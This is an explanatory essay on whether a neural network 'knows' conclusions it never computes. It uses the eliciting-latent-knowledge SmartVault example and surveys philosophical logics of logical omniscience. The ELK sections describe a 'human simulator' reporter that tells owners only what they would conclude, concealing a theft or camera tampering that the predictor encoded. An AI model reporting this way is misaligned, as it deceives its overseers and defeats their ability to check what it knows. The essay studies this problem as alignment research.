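# Implicit knowledge, logical omniscience and unperformed inference in neural networks

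## A predictor that computes the parts of a theft but not the theft

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To produce a single output, a large network computes many intermediate facts about its input, and some of these may together imply a conclusion that the network never computes, which is called an *unperformed inference*. It is unclear whether the network knows that conclusion. Logicians and philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, who hold many beliefs whose consequences they have never worked out. The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, because some researchers want to train systems that report what a network knows and must decide what such a report should include.

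### Weights, activations and forward passes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected units, with information flowing from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, a number called a *weight*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers that the units compute while processing a particular input, so they change with each one. The weights therefore hold what the network retains from training, and the activations hold what it has computed about the current input. In a network that processes images, early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces.

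A *forward pass* is one run through a network's layers, from input to output. It has a fixed number of sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the computation for a token can use only results from the layer below, so in a network with L layers information passes through at most L steps. A longer input adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

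A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing a token and then reading it back as part of its input. Writing T tokens takes T forward passes, each of which can use what the earlier ones wrote. This is called *extended reasoning*, and the intermediate text is called the "chain of thought". He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply long lists of elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid, where every element changes the running result. Models that wrote out the running product solved lists of every length the researchers tried. When the researchers erased that text before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

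Running some layers more than once makes a transformer's pass deeper, but the pass still ends after a known number of steps if the designers set the number of repeats in advance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a "looped" transformer that runs its middle layers three times for every token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had also built its Astra model on a looped design, though the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treated accounts of Astra's architecture as rumour.

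### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with sensors and moving machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a *predictor*, a trained network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecasts that model scores highest.

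Many of the available action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look perfect. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case. They also didn't want the owner to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

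Their alternative was to get the answer from the predictor itself. Suppose it correctly forecasts that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond. The forecast depends on the doctoring, so the doctoring must have left some trace in what the predictor computed. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what humans cannot see or check. The *reporter* is the part of the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward it for matching people's answers about scenes so simple that they are sure what happened, and hope that it still answers well about scenes they cannot follow.

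At least two different reporters would do well in that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for features of the world and whose arrows show which features depend on which, together with the probabilities needed to infer some nodes from others. They did not expect real networks to be so neat, but they argued that a training method should at least work in a case this simple.

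The *direct translator* answers by mapping the predictor's internal facts into human concepts. The human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match. The *human simulator* ignores the predictor's internal facts and answers what a human would conclude from seeing the actions and the video, both observed and forecast. If the fake on the pedestal is good enough, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

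These two reporters give identical answers in the training scenes, so their scores do not separate them. If the human labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves both points, using the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator's training errors follow a learnable pattern, every optimally performing agent is the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that does not favour one optimally performing agent over another could still produce the evaluation simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the original terms, explaining ELK by the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator.

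### Six facts and four steps

The SmartVault story assumes that the predictor has already computed that something is wrong, and the difficulty is to get a reporter that will report it. An invented variation drops that assumption. The vault has three sensors: a camera on the diamond's case, a camera at the gate, and a log in which the guards record deliveries and releases. The predictor forecasts all three until 06:00. During the night, someone dressed as a cleaner stands at the case for a few minutes, mostly blocking the camera's view, and the predictor computes six facts.

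| Fact | Forecast it improves |
|---|---|
| F1. At 02:09 the diamond is the only object in the case. | Case camera: a single bright stone at 02:09 |
| F2. At 02:10 that object goes into a grey bag. | Case camera: a strip of grey at the edge of the picture at 02:10 |
| F3. At 02:12 someone puts a glass copy in the case. | Case camera: a stone again from 02:12, duller by an amount no human would notice |
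| F4. Someone loads the bag, unopened, into van 7. | Gate camera: a grey bag, its neck still tied, behind the van's rear window |
| F5. Van 7 leaves the site at 02:30, and nobody unloads anything from it before 06:00. | Gate camera: van 7 driving out at 02:30. Guard log: no delivery by van 7 before 06:00 |
| F6. Nobody authorised the removal. | Guard log: no entry under "releases" |

The theft follows in four steps, if "stolen" means simply that someone took the diamond off the site without permission:

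1. The diamond was the only object in the case, and that object went into the bag, so the diamond is in the bag (F1 and F2).
2. The bag went into van 7 unopened, so the diamond is in van 7 (step 1 and F4).
3. Van 7 left at 02:30 and nobody unloaded it, so the diamond is off the site (step 2 and F5).
4. Nobody authorised the removal, so the diamond has been stolen (step 3 and F6).

The premises can be joined in other orders, but joining five premises two at a time always takes four joins. F3, the fact about the glass copy, is not one of the premises, but it matters because the copy keeps the case camera's picture looking normal. A person who reviewed the recordings would see a cleaner, a stone in the case before and after, a van leaving, and an empty log. The human simulator would therefore answer no if asked whether anyone has stolen the diamond.

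The predictor never takes these steps because they would not improve any forecast. The strip of grey at the edge of the picture looks the same whether or not the bag holds a diamond, and so does the bag in the back of the van. No alarm sounds, and no guard discovers the loss before 06:00. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the forecasts, so it does not push the predictor towards inferring the theft. Christiano and colleagues similarly observed that, in their own vault example, the predictor's computation ends with the forecast video, after which further computation serves no purpose.

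Small changes to the story would change this result. If a guard were going to write "diamond missing" in the log at 05:00, the forecast of the log would depend on whether the diamond had gone, and training would push the predictor towards working that out. The example therefore stipulates that the story contains no such details and that no activation represents the conclusion of any of the four steps. Real networks may well compute things that their forecasts don't require. The example also leaves open whether the predictor *could* take the four steps if something prompted it to.

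Anyone who heard all six facts would spot the theft at once. But a real predictor might compute millions of facts about a night at the vault, and the owner wouldn't know which six to ask for and would ask about the diamond instead.

The direct translator can translate F3 to answer that the stone in the case at 02:15 is a glass copy, and it can use F4 and F5 to answer where the bag went. But no single fact in the predictor corresponds to the answer to whether the diamond has been stolen. The direct translator could combine five facts and answer yes. Perhaps that still counts as translation, since searching every point in space for a diamond already takes some calculation. Or perhaps a reporter that combines facts this way has stopped translating and begun to reason for itself.

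### Three possible answers

The standard descriptions of ELK do not settle the matter. In the Bayes-net version of the SmartVault, the predictor works out a joint probability distribution over all of its nodes, so it leaves no node unfilled, and for messier systems Christiano and colleagues gave only informal criteria for knowledge. Friedl and colleagues were more exact. They represented an agent's beliefs as a causal model $\mathcal{M}^A$ of its environment, and called an answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ honest when, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

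$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes when it answers. In words, the honest answer is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. But a model fixes these probabilities as a matter of mathematics, whether or not anybody has calculated them. Friedl and colleagues noticed that one agent might draw better inferences than another from the same model because it has more computing power. They put the possibility aside in a footnote and assumed that every agent makes optimal use of its model. An agent of that kind, with the six facts and a variable for theft in its model, would give "stolen" as its honest answer. The vault predictor is not an agent of that kind, and what it knows is still open.

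One answer is that the predictor knows about the theft because the theft follows from what it has computed. On this view, a reporter that answers "yes, stolen" reports the predictor's knowledge, and one that answers "no" or "unknown" omits some of it.

Another view is that the predictor does not know about the theft, because nothing in it ever computed it. It knows six things about a stone, a bag, a van and a missing authorisation. A reporter that answers "stolen" may give the owner a true and very useful answer, but the predictor did not know that answer.

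One could also say that the predictor knows about the theft relative to some amount of further work. The *inference budget* is the amount of computation allowed between the stored or computed facts and the answer. With a budget of four steps, the predictor knows that someone has stolen the diamond. With three, taken in the order above, it knows only that the diamond has left the site, and with none it knows only the six facts. Anyone asking what the predictor knows would then have to specify a budget and say whether the predictor must do the work itself or another system may do it.

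## Logical omniscience and where it comes from

In the standard logic of knowledge, one can prove that the vault predictor knows about the theft. Many philosophers distrust this result because one can also prove, in the same way, that the predictor knows many other things nobody would say it knows.

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this logic in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, explains the idea using rain as an example. If I don't know whether it is raining, my situation could be a wet one or a dry one for all I know. When I look out of the window and see rain, I rule out the dry situations. On Hintikka's account, to know something is to have ruled out every situation in which it is false.

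Logicians usually call these situations *possible worlds*. A possible world settles every question and never contradicts itself. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, treats one as a complete and consistent set of sentences. Write $E$ for the set of worlds compatible with an agent's information, and $[p]$ for the set of worlds in which $p$ is true. Then

$$\text{the agent knows } p \iff E \subseteq [p].$$

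### From possible worlds to omniscience

Suppose an agent knows $p$, and $p$ logically entails $q$. No consistent world makes $p$ true and $q$ false, so $[p] \subseteq [q]$. Since $E \subseteq [p]$, it follows that $E \subseteq [q]$, and the agent knows $q$. The same holds for any number of premises. If the agent knows each of them, they are all true in every world in $E$, and so is whatever they jointly entail.

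Knowledge is also closed under known implication. If an agent knows $p$ and knows that if $p$ then $q$, both are true in every world in $E$, so $q$ is too. Here the conditional can be an ordinary fact, such as "if it rains, the match is off".

A logical truth $T$ holds in every world, so $E \subseteq [T]$ for any $E$, and every agent knows $T$. *Logical omniscience* means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, including all logical truths. Jago lists seven principles that go under this name and notes that closure under entailment implies the other six.

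Replacing knowledge with degrees of confidence doesn't help. Let $P$ assign probabilities to sets of worlds, with the set of all worlds getting 1. A logical truth holds in all worlds, so $P(T) = 1$. And if $A$ entails $B$, the worlds where $B$ is true consist of the $A$-worlds plus whatever $B$-worlds are left over:

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A) \ge P(A).$$

A consequence is therefore never less probable than what entails it. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) point out that if Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, this rule implies that anyone certain of the axioms is certain of the theorem. But before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, he was certain of the axioms and not of the theorem.

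Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that the result also leads to bad advice about what to do. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, but he has carelessly left the answer on a note within Watson's reach. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But under standard decision theory, Watson already assigns the right answer probability 1, so looking takes a little effort and gains nothing.

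### What the vault predictor would know

If the predictor knows the six facts, then $E$ contains only nights on which all six hold. The theft follows from those facts, so "someone has stolen the diamond" is true on every night in $E$, and the predictor knows it. We use the four steps of the inference to prove that $E \subseteq [\text{stolen}]$, but the predictor doesn't have to perform any of them.

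The version with probabilities gives a similar result, but the conclusion only has to be at least as likely as all the premises being true together. That can be unlikely even when each premise is fairly likely. If the predictor is 99% sure of each of the five premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%, so it must be at least 95% sure of the theft. If it is only 80% sure of each, that chance could be as high as 100%, so the theory no longer requires any confidence in the theft.

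The proof does not depend on the length of the inference, so the predictor would know about the theft even if deriving it took four million steps. On the usual view that mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, it would also know every theorem of arithmetic, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and the prime factors of every number. The same would be true of any system that knows anything, which may include a thermostat.

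A more serious defect for ELK is that the theory cannot distinguish a predictor that has inferred the theft from one that has computed only facts that imply it. A second predictor might compute the same six facts and then also infer that the theft occurred. The same worlds would be compatible with its information, because the theft occurs in every world compatible with the six facts. The theory therefore assigns the two predictors the same knowledge, although only the second has a fact about theft for a reporter to translate. Friedl and colleagues' assumption that agents make optimal use of their causal models has the same effect.

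### Stalnaker's diagnosis

One could accept the theory but deny that it describes ordinary agents in the ordinary sense of "know". In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker considered two ways of doing this. The theory might describe ideal agents with unlimited powers of reasoning, or it might describe ordinary agents but in a special sense of "believe", *implicit belief*, which covers everything that follows from what an agent explicitly believes.

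Stalnaker objected that a logically omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning or deliberation, so the idealisation distorts any situation in which agents reason. Physicists can ignore friction when it is small, but in the vault case, assuming omniscience removes the question in dispute, which is whether the predictor has drawn a conclusion. It is also unclear whether omniscience is an ideal at all. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes it defensible to require omniscience of an ideally rational person.

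Hintikka's own, somewhat different defence in 1962 was that someone who knows some premises but denies knowing their consequence is open to criticism, because an argument they would accept could show them the consequence. They would have reached it themselves if they had followed the consequences of what they knew far enough. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm replied that the person deserves criticism for failing to reason, but the statement that they don't know the consequence may still be true. Hintikka's defence also requires an agent who can follow an argument, and nothing in the vault story establishes that the predictor can do so.

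Implicit belief describes the predictor better, since the theft does follow from the six facts. Stalnaker objected that we attribute beliefs largely to explain what agents do, and information an agent cannot access doesn't explain anything it does. He also thought it a mistake to equate the beliefs an agent can use with the sentences it has stored, because a stored sentence may be hard to retrieve and an unstored consequence may be obvious as soon as someone asks. He called logical omniscience "the problem of accessibility" and thought we need to explain which information an agent can access and for what purpose.

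Stalnaker later described a simple machine that illustrates the point, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2026) discusses it at length. The machine takes two whole numbers. One component works out whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together these results determine whether the sum is odd or even, so the machine has that information implicitly. But no output depends on the sum until somebody adds a third component that compares the two results. Similarly, the vault predictor's internal state settles that there was a theft, but none of its forecasts depends on there having been one.

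### Coarse-grained content

Stalnaker nevertheless kept the possible-worlds account of what beliefs are about. Bjerring and Tang trace this to his causal theory of belief. Very roughly, a system believes $p$ when it is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if $p$ were true. If $p$ entails $q$, the system would also be in that state only if $q$ were true, so it believes $q$ as well. The content of a belief is then *coarse-grained*. It is a set of worlds, so two sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same content.

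I find this the most serious argument that the predictor knows about the theft, because it doesn't rest on idealising anybody. If the predictor's internal state occurs, when all goes well, only on nights when the six facts hold, then it occurs only on nights when someone steals the diamond. In that sense the state indicates a theft as reliably as it indicates the six facts together.

This view has an odd consequence for mathematics. All mathematical truths hold in all worlds, so they share a single content, which everybody believes. To explain why people still seem ignorant of mathematics, Stalnaker proposed that they are ignorant about words or symbols, because they don't know that a particular sentence expresses that content. He recognized that this explanation is incomplete. A student may know that each axiom of a logical system is true and that its one rule of inference never leads from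 truth to falsehood. It follows that every theorem of the system is true. If the student's knowledge about sentences is also closed under consequence, the student knows of every theorem that it is true.

### Dividing belief into fragments

Stalnaker's remedy was to allow an agent several bodies of belief, called *fragments*, rather than one. Different fragments guide what the agent does in different circumstances. Each fragment is consistent and includes all of its own consequences, but the agent doesn't necessarily combine fragments.

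The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so on the undivided theory $E$ would be empty and Lewis would have believed everything. On the fragmented theory, one fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were roughly parallel.

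Fragments block inferences in the same way. In Bjerring and Tang's illustration, someone knows in one fragment that it is raining and in another that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains. Neither fragment entails that the game will be cancelled, so the person can know both premises without knowing the conclusion.

Elga and Rayo turned this idea into a decision theory. They represent an agent by a table that pairs each kind of situation with its own probability function. For example, someone may be able to spell "dreamt" but get stuck on a crossword clue asking for an English word that ends in MT. The fact about the spelling has low probability in the row for "working on the puzzle, 'dreamt' not in mind" and high probability in the row for "working on the puzzle, 'dreamt' in mind". Thinking consists of attending to one thing after another, and each shift makes a little more logical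 information available in every row. If Moriarty offers Watson a £100 prize for a £5 bet on a complicated sentence that is contradictory, though not obviously so, Watson can work through its parts until the probability of the whole falls to zero, and then decline the bet.

They had a good reason for wanting many probability functions instead of one with looser rules. A rule that required an agent to respect only *obvious* entailments would still make it respect every entailment that can be reached by obvious steps. Respecting an entailment from $A$ to $B$ means being at least as confident in $B$ as in $A$. Along a chain of obvious steps from $A_1$ to $A_n$, confidence therefore never drops, so the agent is at least as confident in $A_n$ as in $A_1$. All four steps in the vault example are obvious, so a single probability function that respects each of them must also respect the inference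 from the five premises to the theft.

Suppose the predictor has one fragment for each sensor. The case-camera fragment holds F1, F2 and F3, the gate-camera fragment holds F4 and F5, and the guard-log fragment holds F5 and F6. No fragment contains all five premises, so the predictor doesn't know about the theft, which looks like the right result. But the case-camera fragment contains both F1 (the diamond was the only object in the case) and F2 (that object went into the bag), so the predictor knows that the diamond is in the bag, although we stipulated that no activation represents this.

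Bjerring and Tang make a general version of this objection. A fragment that contains the premises and the rules of inference also contains every conclusion that those rules yield, however long the derivation. One could split the fragments until no two premises share one. Bjerring and Tang reply that people whose beliefs were divided so finely could not make even trivial inferences. This reply has less force against a predictor, since nobody has assumed that a predictor is logically competent. But with one fragment per fact, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that the predictor knows six separate things. Each fragment would also still contain everything that its one fact entails, along with all of arithmetic.

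### Impossible worlds

A competing solution keeps a single notion of belief and adds worlds. Hintikka suggested in 1975 that people who cannot follow every consequence of what they know may have to consider some options that seem possible but contain a hidden contradiction. If $E$ includes an *impossible world* where the five premises are true but the theft is not, the predictor knows the premises without knowing the conclusion.

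Deciding which impossible worlds to allow is difficult. In the most permissive version, a world can be any set of sentences, so "it is sunny and windy" can be true in a world where "it is sunny" is false. Agents then need not know even the simplest consequences of what they know, and the theory imposes no logic on their knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) reports the worry that one might as well write down an arbitrary list of the sentences an agent knows. If worlds must obey a weaker logic, as in Hector Levesque's 1984 system, agents still know everything that follows from their knowledge in that logic.

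Bjerring proved that if worlds must settle every question, every impossible world is blatantly impossible, meaning that a single step of reasoning exposes a contradiction. This rules out the compromise of excluding blatantly impossible worlds and keeping those whose contradictions take longer to find. The vault example illustrates the proof. Take a complete world in which the five premises hold and there is no theft. That world must settle whether the diamond is in the bag. If it isn't, the world contradicts F1 and F2 in one step. If it is, the world must also settle whether the diamond is in van 7, and so on down the chain. Somewhere in the four steps, the premises of a step hold and its conclusion doesn't, which makes the world blatantly impossible. Allowing worlds that leave some questions open avoids this result, though Bjerring warns that such worlds raise worries of their own.

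In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) divide a sentence's content into its truth conditions and its topic, so two sentences true in the same worlds can still differ in content.

### Access and the cost of inference

Recent work has moved towards asking what an agent would have to do to reach a consequence. In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake one move at a time without telling the player anything new, because the player had the information but hadn't put it together. Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help explain this, since it is hard to say what impossible situation the player had in mind. He thinks fragments are closer to the truth but still too crude. People can typically combine two or three relevant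 facts but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers an explanation without fragments. It describes a machine that has a fixed time to transform one formula into another by applying a rule. If it succeeds, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops. Such a machine might find that $s_1$ entails $s_2$ and that $s_2$ entails $s_3$, yet run out of time before transforming $s_1$ into $s_3$. Its processing and time limit explain this failure without dividing its beliefs into fragments. This seems to me a better model of a neural network than fragments are, because a forward pass also has a fixed number of steps.

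A logic can also represent the effort that reasoning takes. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, develops a framework that models how much computation an agent's inferences require as she carries out a task by a chosen strategy. Bjerring and Mattias Skipper had earlier introduced an operator, $\langle n \rangle K$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, $\langle n \rangle K A$ means that the agent comes to know $A$ after some chain of $n$ steps of reasoning. If $A$ follows from known premises in $n$ steps, $\langle n \rangle K A$ is true, but $KA$ may still be false. If we count each join in the vault as one step, we could write $\langle 4 \rangle K(\text{stolen})$ without $K(\text{stolen})$, provided that the predictor can take the steps.

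## Explicit and implicit belief in epistemic logic

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up implicit belief in the 1980s, when many of their programs stored information as sentences and derived further sentences from them. Such a program has *explicit beliefs*, which it holds in a form it can use without further derivation. Its *implicit beliefs*, as before, are whatever follows from these. If $\mathrm{Exp}$ is the set of explicit beliefs and $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ is the set of all logical consequences of $X$, then

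$$\mathrm{Imp} = \mathrm{Cn}(\mathrm{Exp}), \qquad \mathrm{Exp} \subseteq \mathrm{Imp}.$$

Implicit belief is logically omniscient by definition, so the vault predictor implicitly believes the conclusions of all four steps. Whether it explicitly believes any of them depends on which inferences explicit belief must be closed under, and three logics of the period yield different results.

To compare them, it helps to write the vault's facts in letters. Let $c$ mean that the diamond was the only object in the case, $b$ that the diamond is in the bag, $v$ that it is in van 7, $o$ that it is off the site, and $n$ that nobody authorised the removal. The five premises and the four conclusions become

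$$c,\quad c \to b,\quad b \to v,\quad v \to o,\quad n \qquad\text{and}\qquad b,\quad v,\quad o,\quad o \wedge n.$$

Steps 1 to 3 now all use modus ponens, the rule that $q$ follows from $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$". Step 4 only joins two sentences with "and". The translation is slightly unfaithful, because the predictor computed only that *an object* went into the bag, while $c \to b$ already mentions the diamond being there. This difference will matter in awareness logic.

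### Situations that are incomplete or contradictory

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) replaced possible worlds with *situations*. Unlike in a possible world, a sentence in a situation can be neither true nor false, or both. A situation that concerns only the vault may leave it undecided whether it is raining in Paris. A situation pieced together from conflicting reports may make it both true and false that the gate was locked. "Not $p$" is true in a situation that makes $p$ false. "$p$ and $q$" is true where both parts are true, and "$p$ or $q$" where at least one is.

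An agent explicitly believes $p$ if $p$ is true in every situation compatible with its state. It implicitly believes $p$ if $p$ is true in every possible world that fits one of those situations. No possible world fits a contradictory situation, so contradictory situations affect only explicit belief.

Explicit belief is still closed under many ordinary inferences. An agent explicitly believes "$p$ and $q$" exactly when it explicitly believes $p$ and explicitly believes $q$. It can also infer "$p$ or $q$" from $p$, cancel a double negation, and turn "not both $p$ and $q$" into "not $p$ or not $q$". But it need not explicitly believe every logical truth, because "$p$ or not $p$" isn't true in a situation that leaves $p$ undecided.

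If a logic allows contradictory situations, a contradiction also no longer implies every statement. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a database in which one person has entered 1986 as the year Alice graduated and another has entered 1987. In ordinary logic, any claim about Bob's salary would follow from these two entries, but in a logic that allows contradictory situations, they imply nothing about Bob.

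This logic gives up modus ponens for explicit belief. "If $p$ then $q$" is short for "not $p$ or $q$". A situation can make $c$ both true and false and leave $b$ undecided. Then $c$ is true, and so is "not $c$ or $b$", because "not $c$" is true, but $b$ isn't true. If the predictor's state allows this situation, the predictor can explicitly believe F1 and F2 without explicitly believing that the diamond is in the bag.

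Fagin and colleagues prove a quick test for what follows in a logic of this kind. To apply it, we write the premises and the conclusion as lists of *clauses*, where a clause is one or more elementary sentences or their negations joined by "or". The premises imply the conclusion exactly when every clause of the conclusion contains a whole clause of the premises. The vault's premises are the clauses $c$, $\neg c \vee b$, $\neg b \vee v$, $\neg v \vee o$ and $n$. The clauses $b$, $v$ and $o$ contain none of these, so the premises don't imply them. The premises don't imply the theft, $o \wedge n$, either, because $n$ is a premise but $o$ still contains none. If the predictor's state allows every situation in which the premises are true, the predictor explicitly believes none of the four conclusions.

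This is the result we want, but the logic gives it for the wrong reason. According to another theorem in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, modus ponens holds again once the agent knows that the situation is *coherent*, meaning that it doesn't make the relevant sentences both true and false. The predictor gets step 1 if it rules out contradictions about $c$, step 2 if it also rules them out about $b$, and steps 3 and 4 if it adds $v$. Nothing in the vault story suggests that the predictor allows for the diamond both being and not being the only object in the case. It failed to infer the theft because no forecast needed it, not because it tolerates contradictions.

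The standard objection to Levesque's logic is that its agents are still perfect reasoners, only in a weaker logic. *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (Fagin et al., 1995) describes a logic in which the truth of "not $p$" is independent of the truth of $p$, and proves that Levesque's agents reason perfectly in it. Such an agent can join a million explicit beliefs into one conjunction without effort. The clause test is fast, but it works only on sentences already in the right form. The paper also shows that, for sentences in general, deciding what follows in the weaker logic is as hard in the worst case as in ordinary propositional logic.

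### Belief plus awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, kept possible worlds and added a filter. At each world $w$, the agent has a set $\mathcal{A}(w)$ of sentences that it is aware of. With $E$ again the set of worlds compatible with its information,

$$\text{the agent explicitly believes } p \iff E \subseteq [p] \ \text{ and } \ p \in \mathcal{A}(w).$$

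The left-hand condition is ordinary, omniscient belief, so explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. The definition does not specify what awareness is. Being aware of a sentence might mean understanding its words, or being able to work out within some fixed time whether it is true.

All four of the vault's conclusions are implicit beliefs, so the awareness set alone decides which are explicit. If it contains only the six facts, none of the conclusions is explicit. But if anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts, the predictor explicitly believes the conclusions of steps 1 to 3, because $b$ is a part of $c \to b$, $v$ is a part of $b \to v$, and $o$ is a part of $v \to o$. Giordani notes in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* that, in general, awareness of parts brings back closure under implication. The theft, $o \wedge n$, is still not an explicit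 belief, because it isn't a part of any premise. In Levesque's logic, by contrast, step 4 is the only one of the four steps that is always allowed.

Economists who use awareness logic usually let an agent be aware of every sentence in a certain vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains all five letters, the predictor explicitly believes all four conclusions. This version works for an agent that has never thought of some possibility, such as a particular outcome of a war, but not for one that has all the concepts and hasn't put them together.

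The awareness set could also contain the six facts and "someone has stolen the diamond" but not the three conclusions before it. The predictor would then explicitly believe in the theft without explicitly believing that the diamond had gone anywhere. The four conclusions can be included or left out in sixteen ways, and a suitable awareness set produces each one. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* reviews a more general theorem, that for any finite set of sentences there is an awareness model in which the agent explicitly believes exactly those sentences. The theorem relies on an agent that considers no world possible and therefore implicitly believes everything. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, its explicit beliefs must be consistent, as the vault's facts and conclusions are.

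Because this logic can produce any answer, it doesn't explain why one of them is correct. Halpern and Pucella accept that the modeler has to explain where the awareness set comes from, but they also give an example that doesn't require the details. Alice wants to know how likely it is that Eve, an eavesdropper, has decrypted a message, not how Eve might have done it. Alice can consider some worlds in which Eve is aware of the message's content and others in which she isn't. For the vault, one could similarly put whatever the predictor has computed into the awareness set. This gives a sensible answer, but only because someone has already decided what counts as having computed a fact.

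Lorini and Song (2022) remove some of the modeller's freedom by calculating awareness from the agent's *belief base*, the collection of sentences it holds. Their logic requires a belief base as its starting point.

Giordani raises a different objection, which applies even if the awareness set is not arbitrary. A mathematician who accepts some axioms may spend months wondering whether a conjecture follows from them. She is aware of the conjecture, and if it does follow, she implicitly believes it. In awareness logic, she therefore explicitly believes it all along, although she is unsure whether it is true. In the vault example, awareness logic similarly implies that if an owner made the predictor aware of the question "Is the diamond in van 7?", the predictor would explicitly believe the answer before it had done any work on the question.

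Giordani also points out that nothing in awareness logic connects implicit beliefs to explicit ones. An agent can implicitly believe an elementary sentence that doesn't follow from anything it explicitly believes. His own logic starts from a database of explicit beliefs and defines the implicit ones as whatever follows from it.

### A base set and a limited set of rules

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, likewise started from a set of sentences, and developed the idea further in a 1986 book. In this *deduction model*, an agent has a base set $B$ of sentences and a set $R$ of inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows from $B$. The agent believes exactly what it can derive:

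$$\text{the agent believes } p \iff B \vdash_R p.$$

Halpern and Pucella treat this as a special case of algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever a given algorithm answers "yes" to.

The deduction model doesn't need the translation into letters. Let $B$ be the six facts, and give the predictor some or all of the following rules:

1. If $x$ is the only object in a place, and the object in that place goes into $y$, then $x$ is in $y$.
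2. If $x$ is in $y$, and $y$ goes into $z$ unopened, then $x$ is in $z$.
3. If $x$ is in $z$, and $z$ leaves the site without anyone unloading it, then $x$ is off the site.
4. If $x$ is off the site and nobody authorised its removal, then someone has stolen $x$.

Without rule 1, the predictor believes only the six facts, whatever other rules it has. With rules 1 and 2, it also believes that the diamond is in the bag and in van 7. Adding rule 4 without rule 3 changes nothing, because rule 4 needs rule 3's conclusion. Sixteen selections of these rules are possible, but they produce only five outcomes, since the predictor can't believe a conclusion without believing the ones it depends on. This is more realistic than awareness logic, in which the predictor could explicitly believe the conclusion about the theft without explicitly believing the intermediate conclusions.

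A base and some rules also describe things one can look for in the predictor. If it has a mechanism that tracks objects inside other objects, that is evidence for rule 2, regardless of what anyone wants the predictor to believe about the theft.

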